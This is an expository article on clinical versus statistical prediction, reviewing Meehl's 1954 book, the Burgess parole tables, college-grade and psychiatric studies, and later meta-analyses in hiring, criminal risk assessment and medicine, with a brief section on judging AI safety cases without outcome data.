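# Clinical versus statistical prediction and the limits of unaided expert judgment

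## The question and the terms it needs

Clinical versus statistical prediction is a long-running question in psychology. The question is whether an expert who weighs the facts can predict a person's behavior more accurately than a formula that combines the same facts. A parole board, for example, has to predict whether a prisoner will commit another crime if released. The prisoner's file gives their age, offense, earlier convictions and work record, and perhaps a psychiatrist's report. The board members can read the file, discuss it and reach a judgment, or a clerk can score each fact, add up the scores and look up how often past parolees with that total committed new crimes. The sociologist Ernest Burgess compared the two methods for the Illinois parole board in 1928, and researchers have since done the same for psychiatric patients, students and job applicants. The psychologist Paul Meehl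 gave the question its modern form in a 1954 book.

Clinical judgment, also called holistic judgment, means that an expert combines the facts of a case informally, in the head or in discussion with colleagues. The term also applies outside medicine, for example to a dean who reads an application and decides that the student will cope. A mechanical rule is any fixed procedure that always turns the same facts into the same prediction. An actuarial rule, or statistical rule, is a mechanical rule built from the recorded outcomes of past cases. If a parole board refused everyone with three earlier convictions, it would be following a mechanical rule, but the rule would be actuarial only if the board had chosen the number three by counting what earlier parolees went on to do. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a tax credit, where fixed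 thresholds for income and expenses determine who qualifies without any prediction. Much of the literature loosely uses "actuarial" or "statistical" for all mechanical rules, including ones whose weights were chosen without data on outcomes.

A cue is a fact about a case that is used to make the prediction, such as a test score or a prior offense. The criterion is the later outcome that the prediction is checked against.

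### Collecting facts and combining them

The dispute is only about how to combine facts once someone has collected them, and collecting them often takes skill. A nurse may notice that a patient is withdrawn and write the word on the chart, and "withdrawn" can then go into a formula like any test score. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, make this point against critics who took the case for formulas to be a case for mental tests over interviews. An expert can interpret test scores by judgment, or a clerk can put them into an equation, and the same goes for interview notes and life histories. If formulas prove more accurate, it does not follow that interviews are worthless or that anyone can conduct them.

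Anyone who uses both methods to make decisions about individuals needs a policy for when the two disagree, though practitioners sometimes say that using both leaves nothing to argue about. The methods can be combined in research, where a hunch from the clinic can suggest what to count. But in most fields, according to Grove and Meehl, they disagree in a sizable percentage of cases. Grove and Meehl imagine a dental school applicant named Jones. The formula predicts that Jones will succeed, but the admissions committee, working from the same file, expects Jones to struggle. The school cannot both admit and reject Jones. A sensible policy for such cases would depend on which method has the better record.

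### What a fair comparison requires

Both methods have to predict the same cases, but experts often have the option of answering "doubtful". If a psychiatrist skips the 30 hardest files in a batch of 100 and a clerk uses a table to predict all of them, the psychiatrist's score will look better than it should because it covers only the 70 easier files. In their review of the literature, Grove and Meehl left out such comparisons unless they could treat "doubtful" as a middle answer between yes and no.

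Both methods must also be judged against the same criterion, which should not depend on the prediction. If the staff who forecast a patient's recovery later help decide whether the patient recovered, their forecast can influence that decision. Grove and Meehl suspect that this happened in a 1941 study of electroshock treatment and favored the psychiatrists, who were still much less accurate than the statistical method.

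The rule must not have any information that the expert lacks, but the expert may have more information than the rule. Suppose that college counselors see a student's test score, school grades and questionnaire and then interview the student, while the formula uses only the score and the grades. If the counselors predict better, nobody can tell whether they combined the facts well or just had more of them. If they predict no better, a lack of information cannot explain the result, because they had everything the formula had. In most of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the expert had extra information, and the formula had none in any of them.

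### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure of accuracy is the hit rate, the share of predictions that come true. It can mislead badly when one outcome is common. If 80 of every 100 parolees stay out of trouble, a board that predicts success for everybody has a hit rate of 80 percent, even though it has not distinguished between prisoners at all.

Validity is the correlation between predictions and the criterion. A validity of 0 means the predictions have no linear relation to the outcome, and 1 means they have a perfect positive linear relation to it. The square of the validity is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, so predictions with a validity of 0.6 account for 36 percent.

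Probability forecasts can rank people in the right order even if every number is wrong. Discrimination is how well predictions rank cases by risk. Researchers often measure it by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen parolee who reoffended was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen parolee who did not. With an AUC of 0.7, about 70 in 100 such pairs are ranked correctly, compared with 50 by chance. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match observed rates. If a parole board's forecasts are well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 prisoners it puts at a 20 percent risk should reoffend. Halving all of the board's forecasts would leave the ranking unchanged, but the stated risks would then be half the true ones.

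Cross-validation means testing a rule on cases not used to build it. A formula fitted to one set of cases picks up chance features of that set along with the real pattern, and those chance features do not recur in new cases. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces an example from Meehl's book in which a crude index had a validity of 0.62 on the cases used to build it and 0.52 on 47 new ones. Experts predict outcomes they have not seen, so a fair comparison with them would use the 0.52.

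### Meehl's book

Paul Meehl, who died in 2003, spent his whole career at the University of Minnesota. Waller and Lilienfeld (2005), in *Paul Everett Meehl*, record that he took his doctorate there at 25, chaired the psychology department from 1951 to 1957, also held appointments in law, medicine and philosophy, and became president of the American Psychological Association in 1962. He was a clinical insider who taught psychotherapy to psychiatrists in training. Recht writes that Freud's school drew Meehl to psychology, but that he then studied under a strictly statistical, anti-Freudian faculty.

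*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* grew out of lectures from 1947, and Meehl had trouble finding a publisher for it. The book compares how accurately an actuarial rule and a clinician predict which of a few possible outcomes will occur, given the same fixed set of facts about a person. The comparison excludes open-ended questions, for which Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strict the criteria for inclusion were. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate. Grove and Meehl report that the exception's statistics were inflated and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie. Ties matter because a formula that only equals the expert is usually much cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a Veterans Administration case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having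 a clerk apply a formula under a psychologist's supervision.

Recht summarizes the book as claiming that statistical prediction would never be worse than clinical prediction. Meehl's own wording in 1954 was more careful. The results were surprisingly one-sided, but he thought they did not yet justify a strong generalization. There were few studies, and he pointed out that nearly all of them predicted one of three things: success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis. Little was known about how good the clinicians were. Only five studies scored them individually, so averaging could have hidden an outstanding judge. Some researchers had also tested their formulas on the same cases they used to set the weights, which makes a formula look more accurate than it is. But in eight of the fifteen studies that combined several cues, the weights came from somebody's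 judgment or some other crude method, which should have made the formula less accurate.

### Allport's objection and Hill's reply

Some psychologists thought that no number of such studies could settle the matter, because a group's record has no bearing on any individual member. Gordon Allport had made this argument in 1942, in a passage that Meehl quotes. Allport wrote that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial." If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so. In Allport's view, that delinquent either will or won't offend again, and someone who knew all the causes at work in his life could say which.

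Bradford Hill, an epidemiologist and an early advocate of randomized trials, met the same complaint in medicine. His 1952 reply, which Recht quotes, was aimed at medical critics, but it also applies to Allport's complaint. If each patient is unique, Hill wrote, then "the bottom falls out of the clinical approach as well as the statistical." A doctor who prefers one treatment to another is relying on what happened to earlier patients, whether two or three or twenty, and so is also using a count, though a small and unrecorded one.

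Hill's reply establishes that the clinician needs groups as much as the statistician does. It does not quite establish that 80 percent is the right number for this delinquent. Allport was correct that complete knowledge of the causes would allow a better forecast, but nobody on a parole board has it, so what should the board say instead? Take 100 delinquents whose files look identical, and let *q* be the share who will reoffend. Score each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not, so that low scores are good. A forecaster who gives everyone the probability *p* then gets an average score of

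*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and this is lowest when *p* equals *q*. With *q* at 0.8, saying "80 percent" for each of them yields an average of 0.16. Saying "certain to reoffend" for each yields 0.20, even though it is right 80 times in 100. As long as the files are all there is to go on, the group's rate is the best available forecast for the individual.

Grove and Meehl use Russian roulette to argue that averages matter even for an event that happens only once. Suppose a captor forces a prisoner to play once, but lets him choose between a revolver with five live rounds and one empty chamber and a revolver with one live round and five empty chambers. The prisoner would be mad not to care which he picks. Grove and Meehl do concede that the reference class problem is a real difficulty. A patient belongs to many groups at once, and the suicide rate, for example, differs between groups, so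 the number depends on which group the statistician chooses. Neither Hill's reply nor the revolver example solves this problem.

Recht has a different worry, that the comparison is set up to favor statistics. He proves a general version of the result above. For any scoring method, once people agree to judge forecasts by their average score, the best forecast for a case depends only on how often the outcome occurs among cases with the same recorded facts. Statistics then wins almost by definition. But the proof concerns the true rate, which nobody knows in advance. A table made from too few cases, or from outdated ones, can get that rate badly wrong, and an expert might do better, so people have to test whether an actual rule beats an actual expert. Scoring by averages also leaves room for individual insight. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice a decisive fact that the table omits,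 such as a broken leg that will keep a man from his usual Friday movie. But his book closes with the words "always the actuary will have the final word," because clinicians claim such exceptions in more than one case, and somebody can count how often they are right.

### When there are no outcomes to count

All of this assumes past cases with known outcomes, and people who judge the safety of new AI systems may not have them. A developer may offer a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor, who may work inside or outside the company that built the system, then has to judge whether its safety has been shown. The task resembles a parole board's, with test results in place of a criminal record, but a parole board can look up what thousands of earlier parolees did. For a new AI system, the outcomes needed to build an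 actuarial rule may not exist, because the harm in question may never have occurred and earlier systems may be a poor guide to this one. Recht remarks that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, the clinician and the actuary are both stuck. The questions about AI are therefore whether the long record of experts predicting less accurately than formulas should lower anyone's trust in these assessors, and what the assessors could use instead of their own judgment when nobody has the data to build a rule.

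## Experts and rules compared on the same cases

The first recorded comparison took place in Illinois prisons in the 1920s, and most later ones follow the same plan. A researcher collects an expert's forecast for each case in a set, applies a rule to the same files, and checks both against what happened.

### Parole

Burgess worked from the official files of men whom the Illinois board had already paroled. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, explains how the rule worked. Burgess picked 21 factors, including the offense, earlier convictions, work record and punishments in prison. He split each factor into classes and counted how many men in each class had violated parole. At Joliet prison the overall violation rate was 28.4 percent. It was 44.4 percent among men with no work record, 30.3 percent among casual workers, 24.3 percent among irregular workers and 12.2 percent among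 regular workers. A man earned one point for each factor on which his class had a lower rate than the whole prison, so at Joliet irregular work earned a point and casual work did not. All factors had equal weight, and the total score could range from 0 to 21.

According to Recht, only one of the 68 men who scored at least 16 points violated parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men who scored fewer than five.

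Prison psychiatrists had also marked men as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or doubtful. The table compares their accuracy with the rule's. It has two rows for the rule because Meehl's 1954 book, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, and Recht's 2025 paper give different figures.

| Forecaster | Right when predicting success | Right when predicting violation |
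|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist A | 85% | 30% |
| Psychiatrist B | 80% | 51% |
| Rule (1954 figures) | 76% | 69% |
| Rule (2025 figures) | 86% | 51% |

The figures for the rule look contradictory, but both sets can be right. A score becomes a yes-or-no forecast only when somebody picks a cut-off, and moving the cut-off changes the hit rates. Suppose the rule predicts violation for a share *f* of the men. The men who violate parole are then the correct predictions of violation plus the mistaken predictions of success. With the 2025 figures and the Joliet violation rate,

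0.51*f* + 0.14(1 − *f*) = 0.284

and *f* comes to about 0.39. The 1954 figures give

0.69*f* + 0.24(1 − *f*) = 0.284

and *f* comes to about 0.10. Recht states that the rule predicted success for anyone with at least ten points. Meehl's numbers fit a lower cut-off, at which the rule predicts violation only for the worst tenth of the men and is right more often when it does.

How the psychiatrists compare with the rule depends on the cut-off. Grove and Meehl write that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the rule at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, but the slight advantage disappears with the ten-point cut-off. The psychiatrists also had an easier task, because the rule made a forecast for every man, while their percentages leave out the men they called doubtful. Grove and Meehl describe these men as a sizable fraction of the cases, though Meehl could not tell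 from Burgess's report how many there were.

Accounts of the study's size differ too. Meehl and Recht both describe 1,000 parolees and two psychiatrists, while Grove and Meehl give 3,000 parolees and three psychiatrists and call the 1,000 in Meehl's book a slip. Vold, writing three years after Burgess's report, confirms that Burgess took 1,000 files from each of three institutions. But the scores that Recht quotes probably come from Joliet alone. Recht's figures of one man in 68 (1.5 percent) and 19 in 25 (76 percent) match the lowest and highest rates in the table of 1,000 Joliet cases that Burgess describes in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936). The number of psychiatrists remains unclear, since Meehl and Recht give hit rates for two, and Grove and Meehl give none for a third.

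Grove and Meehl also disagree with Vold about how factors were classed as favorable, which affects whether the comparison was fair. Grove and Meehl say that experts decided. Vold says that Burgess used the violation rates and then tested the rule on the same men. Vold's account is more believable, since an expert is unlikely to have decided beforehand that irregular work is a good sign and casual work a bad one. If Vold is right, the rule had an advantage, because Burgess built it knowing the outcomes. The advantage was probably small, because Burgess fitted no weights and, with 1,000 men per prison, chance would have distorted mainly the rates for the smallest classes.

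Experts did worse in a later parole study. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, summarize a study by Carroll and colleagues, who followed prisoners considered for parole in Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978. An interviewer rated each prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime and potential for assault. The board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of its 743 final decisions. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, and no rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome. A formula that used only the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. The formula was still a weak predictor, accounting for about 5 percent of the variation.

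The interviewers did somewhat better on the seriousness of new crimes. Among parolees convicted again, the interviewers' ratings of assaultive potential correlated 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, but whether the parolee had used heroin correlated 0.45. The study put the interviewers at a slight disadvantage, because the prisoners they thought worst were not released and so were left out of the follow-up. But the board released 84.7 percent of prisoners, so this can hardly explain a correlation near zero.

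### College grades

In a study published in 1943, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared counselors with a statistical rule in predicting the first-quarter grades of 162 freshmen who entered the University of Minnesota's arts college in 1939. For the rule, a clerk put each student's high school rank and college aptitude test score into an equation derived from an earlier group of students. The five counselors, four of them with doctorates, had far more information. They had the same two numbers, further aptitude and achievement tests, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, an interviewer's notes, and an eight-page form on which students described such things as their hobbies and whether they had a quiet place to study. The counselor also interviewed the student before making a forecast.

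For the 89 women, the counselors' validity was 0.69 and the equation's was 0.70. For the 73 men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Squaring the men's figures gives 12 and 20 percent of the variation in grades, and Grove and Meehl call this eight-point gap significant. Meehl's book had reported no significant difference between the methods, which is the safer reading because a correlation computed on 73 people has a standard error of about 0.1, as large as the gap between 0.35 and 0.45. The study therefore does not prove that the equation was better, but the counselors' interview, long form and extra tests together did not visibly improve their forecasts.

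*Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* describes two other college studies that report each judge's results separately. In 1936 Henry Chauncey compared three members of Harvard's freshman dean's office with a formula, using a random sample of 100 freshmen. The formula used school rank and entrance examination scores. The judges also read letters of recommendation, a record of activities and the student's reasons for choosing Harvard. The validities of the formula and the three judges were all in the 0.60s. One judge did better than the formula, but with 100 students the difference could easily be due to chance.

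In a study by Melton, 14 counselors interviewed a total of 543 freshmen for 45 minutes to an hour each and then predicted their grades. Eleven counselors were less accurate than a two-variable equation. The other three were more accurate, but none significantly so, and a few of any 14 similar judges will do well by chance. Meehl thought that researchers would have to follow the same judges over time to distinguish skill from luck. Counselors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own also tended to do worse than the equation, though that result was only borderline significant. The counselors were graduate students, so the study is weaker evidence about experienced experts than Sarbin's. Dawes later reported a similar result for graduate admissions at Oregon, where the committee again had more information than the formula.

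### Psychiatric patients

Phyllis Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia tested a rule, a 30-item scale that raters scored from the patient's social history and psychiatric examination. Some items were nearly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" in Freud's scheme. Wittman weighted the items by judgment instead of fitting the weights to the patients' outcomes. She based the weights on how often earlier studies had mentioned each item and how much importance they gave it. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment, and a staff meeting rated the results afterward. The hit rates are approximate because Grove and Meehl took them from a graph in Wittman's paper.

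| Outcome | Psychiatrists right | Scale right | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 52% | 90% | 56 |
| Much improved | 41% | 86% | 66 |
| Improved | 36% | 75% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 34% | 46% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 49% | 85% | 139 |

The scale's predictions were correct for about 81 percent of all 343 patients, and the psychiatrists' for about 45 percent. Predicting "unimproved" for everybody would have been correct for 41 percent, so the psychiatrists' judgment added little.

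The staff's own forecasts probably influenced the outcome ratings, but that would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate. The scale may also look more accurate than it was, if the cut-offs for which totals meant remission and which meant no improvement were chosen after seeing the results. Still, four cut-offs are too few to create a lead of 36 points over 343 patients.

Many of the items on Wittman's scale were the kind of impressions that psychiatrists form in their ordinary work, so the scale relied on clinical skill for its facts and only added them up. The crude index from Meehl's book that kept a validity of 0.52 on new cases combined clinical judgments in the same way. It predicted clients' later progress from several factors that skilled readers of social work cases had rated using the clients' first interviews. The three readers also made their own yes-or-no predictions from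 the same interviews, but no reader's predictions had any validity, and the readers did not agree with one another.

In Lewis Goldberg's 1965 study, judges had to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire. Roughly, a psychotic patient has lost touch with reality, while a neurotic one is anxious or distressed but has not. Meehl had predicted in 1956 that no linear formula would do this as accurately as experienced clinicians, according to an abstract by Goldberg in Alpha Architect's *The search for configural relationships in personality assessment* (2013), a post on an investment blog. Meehl expected the scores to be "configural", meaning that the significance of a high score on one scale would depend on the other scores, which a clinician might take into account but a weighted sum cannot.

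Goldberg's best-known rule is a simple sum:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

L is the Lie scale, which detects implausibly virtuous answers. Pa stands for paranoia, Sc for schizophrenia, Hy for hysteria and Pt for psychasthenia, an old term for obsessive worry. The average person scores 50 on each scale. The rule classifies a patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more, and as neurotic if it is lower. Suppose a patient scores 50 on L, 68 on Pa, 74 on Sc, 62 on Hy and 71 on Pt. L, Pa and Sc add up to 192, and subtracting Hy and Pt, which add up to 133, leaves 59, so the rule classifies the patient as psychotic. If the schizophrenia score were 58 instead of 74, the total would be 43 and the same patient would be classified as neurotic.

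Dawes and colleagues put the rule's accuracy at about 70 percent and list Goldberg's study among those in which statistical methods were more accurate than the judges. Goldberg tested both novices and experts against a very large number of formulas. He later gave experts a simple rule for the same task, and their judgments were still less valid than the rule alone. Meehl had picked the task as one favorable to clinicians, and his prediction was wrong.

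But 70 percent is not very impressive when a coin toss gets 50. Accuracy was also measured against other clinicians' psychiatric diagnoses, which may have been wrong. And the rule works only if a clinician has first established that the patient has one of the two conditions. Somebody with an average score of 50 on all five scales gets a total of 50, which the rule classifies as psychotic.

### Medicine

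In Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that had until then been fatal, pathologists rated patients' biopsy slides on nine features they considered relevant and also rated the overall severity of each slide. Dawes and colleagues report that the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, while a formula combining the nine feature ratings had a modest but significant one. The pathologists could identify features that mattered for survival, but they did not make effective use of them in their overall ratings.

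Doctors have won some comparisons in which they examined the patient themselves. Dawes and colleagues cite two from 1989. Brannen and colleagues found that a critical care physician predicted more accurately than APACHE-II, a scoring system for intensive care patients. Sutton found that doctors who had seen the patients made better diagnoses than a formula based on Bayes' theorem. In both cases the doctors may have noticed something at the bedside that the rule could not use. Lee and colleagues had removed that possibility in 1986 by giving doctors a one-page summary that contained every fact in the statistical model, and the model did better. APACHE-III, a later version of the intensive care score, also predicted which patients would leave the hospital alive better than physicians did.

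### From accuracy to decisions

Even when an expert loses a fair comparison, the result applies only to the cases compared. In 1976 Libby asked loan officers to identify the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74 percent of the time, and Dawes and colleagues report that a statistical method was right 82 percent of the time. But half of Libby's firms failed, and ordinary borrowers fail far less often. Suppose that 20 of a bank's 1,000 borrowers will go bankrupt, and that the statistical method correctly classifies 82 percent of the failing firms and 82 percent of the sound ones. It would flag about 16 of the 20 failures along with 176 sound firms, so only about one flag in 12 would be right. For the loan officers, at 74 percent, about one in 18 would be right. The statistical method would still do better, but a bank that turned away every firm it flagged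 would reject 11 sound firms for each one that would have failed.

The parole studies include only prisoners whom a board chose to release, so they cannot show how well anyone would have predicted the behavior of those it refused. The data on outcomes were also incomplete. Vold complained that the authorities lost touch with discharged men, who could change their names or leave the state, and he thought it "preposterous" to treat men with no recorded violation as law-abiding.

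Even a good forecast may not improve the decision. Illinois began using prediction tables in 1933, and the parole board received each man's statistical risk with the rest of his file. Burgess did not want the board to apply the tables "too mechanically". Its members also had a psychiatrist's report and a hearing with the prisoner, and he expected them to use their own judgment. Three years later he reported that violations at one institution were 24.4 percent below what the table predicted. At another they were 40 percent below, or 18.8 percent after correcting for the board's selection of lower-risk men. Burgess credited the board's choices, better supervision and the general fall in crime. He had no comparison group, so it is unknown how much the tables contributed.

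His figures also count against the tables in one respect. If men with a given score violated parole less often than the table predicted, the table overstated their risk, even if it ranked them correctly. Parole officers also received the forecasts, and Burgess wrote that their job was to prevent the predicted failures. Some of the error may therefore have come from violations that officers prevented.

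Somebody also has to choose the cut-off, and hit rates alone are not enough to decide it. Among 1,000 men like those at Joliet, 284 would violate parole if released. A board that refused parole to the lowest-scoring tenth would prevent about 69 violations and keep about 31 men in prison who would have done well. A board that refused everyone with fewer than ten points would prevent about 199 violations but keep about 191 men in prison who would have done well. The better policy depends on how much harm a typical violation does and how bad it is to keep a man in prison who would have done well.

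## What the meta-analyses found, and why medicine differs

Some studies favor experts and others favor rules, so reviewers have tried to collect every comparison in a field and count the results. A meta-analysis is a review that also pools the numbers statistically. In meta-analyses of psychology, hiring and criminal justice, rules did better than experts, but in two recent reviews of medicine, doctors did about as well as rules.

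### The count of 136 studies

The best-known meta-analysis is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, which William Grove and colleagues published in 2000. Grove had previewed it four years earlier in his paper with Meehl. Grove and Meehl wrote that the team looked for English-language studies, from the 1920s onward, that compared human judgment with a mechanical rule in predicting behavior or health. The rule could be a fitted equation or a single test score with an arbitrary cut-off. The human judges ranged from people with no experience of the task to senior medical specialists.

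The 136 studies contained 617 comparisons, spread very unevenly. Goldberg's study of psychotic and neurotic patients supplied a disproportionate share. To keep such studies from dominating the results, the team counted each study once, using its median gap between experts and rules.

Some studies reported hit rates and others reported correlations, so the team converted both to a common scale. A hit rate *p* became the arcsine of its square root. If the expert is right 50 percent of the time and the rule 60 percent, the gap is

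arcsin √0.60 − arcsin √0.50 = 0.886 − 0.785 ≈ 0.10

and the team treated a gap of 0.1 or more as a clear win. For correlations, that is roughly 0.57 against 0.50. In the middle of the range a clear win takes 9 or 10 points of hit rate. The scale stretches toward the ends, so against an expert who is right 90 percent of the time a lead of about five points is enough.

Rules were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. The corresponding counts in the 1996 preview were 64, 8 and 64.

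Both camps can cite this tally truthfully, because experts did about as well as the rule or better in 73 of the 136 studies, and rules did about as well as the expert or better in 128. But rules won 63 of the 71 studies with a clear winner. If each of those had been a coin toss, the chance of rules winning at least 63 would be less than one in a billion. Grove and Meehl call the literature "almost 100% consistent", which is right only if a tie counts for the rule. Counting ties that way makes sense for a hospital choosing the cheaper method, but not for someone who only wants to know which is more accurate. The true share of ties may be higher, because the team left out studies that reported no significant difference without giving accuracy figures.

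Grove and Meehl had hoped to learn from the eight exceptions where experts excel, but they found no pattern. The eight came from scattered fields, and physicians were not over-represented among the experts who beat the rule. In seven of the eight, the experts had information that the rule lacked, but so did the experts in most of the 136 studies. If six in ten did, eight studies picked at random would include seven or more with this feature about one time in ten. Across all the studies, extra information made no significant difference to the gap between rule and expert. The rule's lead was wider where the experts could interview the person.

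The psychologist Robert Holt did not accept the general conclusion, and in 1978 and 1986 he was still arguing against a policy of using a formula wherever one was feasible. Grove and Meehl allow that someone who favors judgment could see the eight studies as a small set of tasks that experts really do better. They answer that chance and the experts' extra information would produce about this many exceptions, and that nobody has replicated a clear one. But eight studies are too few to rule out a real pattern, and the later work on medicine suggests there may be one.

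Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, calculated from 48 effect sizes that statistical methods were 13 percent more accurate than clinical judgment. The gain was 17 percent for violent or criminal behavior, according to *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*, a Palo Alto University guide for forensic psychologists. The same guide gives Grove's average gain as about 10 percent. These advantages are modest. If 13 percent is a proportional gain, a statistical rule would get 68 cases in 100 right where an expert gets 60.

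### Hiring and admissions

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of job applicants and students. The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and often had more information than the rule. The table gives the average validities.

| Outcome | Rule | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
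| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Many of the rules were equations fitted to the same people whose performance they predicted, so Kuncel and colleagues lowered the validities of those equations to estimate how well they would predict for new people. Under the harshest correction, the rules no longer outperformed the experts on two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not outperform the rules on any.

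The rules' 0.44 for job performance is probably too high. Kuncel and colleagues list the correlation and sample size for each of the nine samples behind it. One study was far larger than the rest, so they weighted it as if it were of median size. With those weights, the experts average 0.28, as published, but the rules average only 0.38, even before any correction for overfitting. Weighting the largest study by its full sample of 3,645 people raises the rules' average to 0.43, so the published comparison may have mixed two sets of weights. At 0.38, the rules improve on the experts by about a third, whereas Kuncel and colleagues report an improvement of more than half. The rules still did better than the experts in all nine samples, so the correction doesn't change which method predicted better.

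Suppose a firm hires the top 30 of every 100 applicants. If scores follow a bell curve, those 30 will average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on whatever score the firm uses to rank them. Multiplying 1.16 by the score's validity gives their expected performance. With the experts' validity of 0.28, the new employees would perform 0.32 standard deviations better than the average applicant. With a rule, they would perform 0.44 standard deviations better if its validity is 0.38, and 0.51 better if its validity is 0.44.

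The near-tie on "other academic outcomes" comes from three small studies with conflicting results. In one of them, with 38 students, faculty ratings had a validity of 0.74 and the rule 0.54. The rule had the higher validity in the other two, 0.50 to 0.42 and 0.40 to 0.19. These results are weak evidence on whether professors can judge such outcomes as well as a rule can.

The meta-analyses also reuse old studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, two of the six samples for predicting grades come from Sarbin's study of Minnesota freshmen, which was already in Meehl's book.

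### Predicting crime

In 1981 John Monahan estimated from five studies that clinicians who predicted violence were right at most a third of the time. In 1983 the American Psychiatric Association cited the early research to the US Supreme Court and argued that psychiatrists should not testify about a defendant's long-term dangerousness. The Court disagreed and said the proposal was like asking it to "disinvent the wheel".

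How good a hit rate of one in three is depends on how common violence is. If ten of every 100 patients go on to commit violence, a clinician who picks patients at random will be right one time in ten, so a clinician who is right one time in three is right more than three times as often as chance. Douglas Mossman reanalyzed the early research in 1994 with a method that accounts for this, and found that clinicians distinguished violent from nonviolent patients modestly better than chance, though actuarial methods did better than clinicians.

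Agencies quickly adopted risk assessment tools, which list the risk factors an assessor must rate. By 2010 there were more than 400 of them. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, found the evidence that these tools beat unaided judgment surprisingly weak. Nine systematic reviews had concluded that structured assessment was better, but none had directly compared tools with unstructured judgments. Of the 46 primary studies of unstructured judgment in those reviews, two thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier and 89 percent had a high risk of bias. Many of these studies used legal or administrative decisions in place of forecasts, which is a poor substitute because the law may require a board to release a man it thinks is dangerous.

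The team then did the missing review. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies that compared the two directly, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments. The team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for its result. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did. This advantage held after accounting for the studies' risk of bias, and across different populations and settings. The result agrees with the earlier reviews and rests on much better evidence.

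One apparent exception is a well-known 2018 experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid. Volunteers recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. But they learned after each of 50 predictions whether they had been right, and practicing clinicians seldom get such feedback. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment without feedback in 2020, the tools did significantly better than the volunteers.

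Some tools improve on unaided judgment without using a formula to reach the conclusion. Actuarial tools add up ratings by a fixed method, while tools for "structured professional judgment" give assessors a list of factors to rate but let them draw the overall conclusion. Palo Alto University cites a 2011 review by Singh, Grann and Fazel of 68 studies, in which the two designs predicted violence about equally well. If that is right, much of the benefit may come from making every assessor consider the same well-chosen facts, and less from the arithmetic.

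Neither design is very accurate. In a 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues, 41 percent of the people whom violence tools rated high risk later offended violently, while 91 percent of those rated low risk did not. Some published validities are also inflated. Singh and colleagues found in 2013 that studies by a tool's own designers reported predictive validity about twice as high as independent studies did.

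### The medical reviews

Medical rules can be diagnostic, for working out whether a patient has a disease now, or prognostic, for predicting what will happen to the patient later. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, screened 10,155 titles and abstracts on diagnostic rules and kept 31 studies, which yielded 46 comparisons on 13 conditions, from blood clots to sore throats. In each study, doctors and the rule had to assess the same patients at about the same stage, and a current, objective test had to establish who had the disease. The study also had to test the rule on patients from a different time, place or setting than those used to build it, a requirement Grove and Meehl do not list.

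Sanders and colleagues compared how many patients the doctors and the rule each cleared, or classified as free of the disease, and what share of those cleared patients actually had it. That share was similar in 36 of the 46 comparisons, smaller for the rule in two, and larger for the rule in eight. The rule never had a smaller share while also clearing more patients.

Their conclusion that rules are "rarely superior" slightly understates the rules' performance, because it doesn't count as superior a rule that matches the doctors on missed cases and clears more patients. If a method wins whenever it does better on one measure and no worse on the other, the doctors won 16 of the 46 comparisons, the rules won 9, 17 were ties and 4 were trade-offs. The doctors had access to the rule's result in five of the 46 comparisons, which included two of the doctors' wins and two of the rules' wins.

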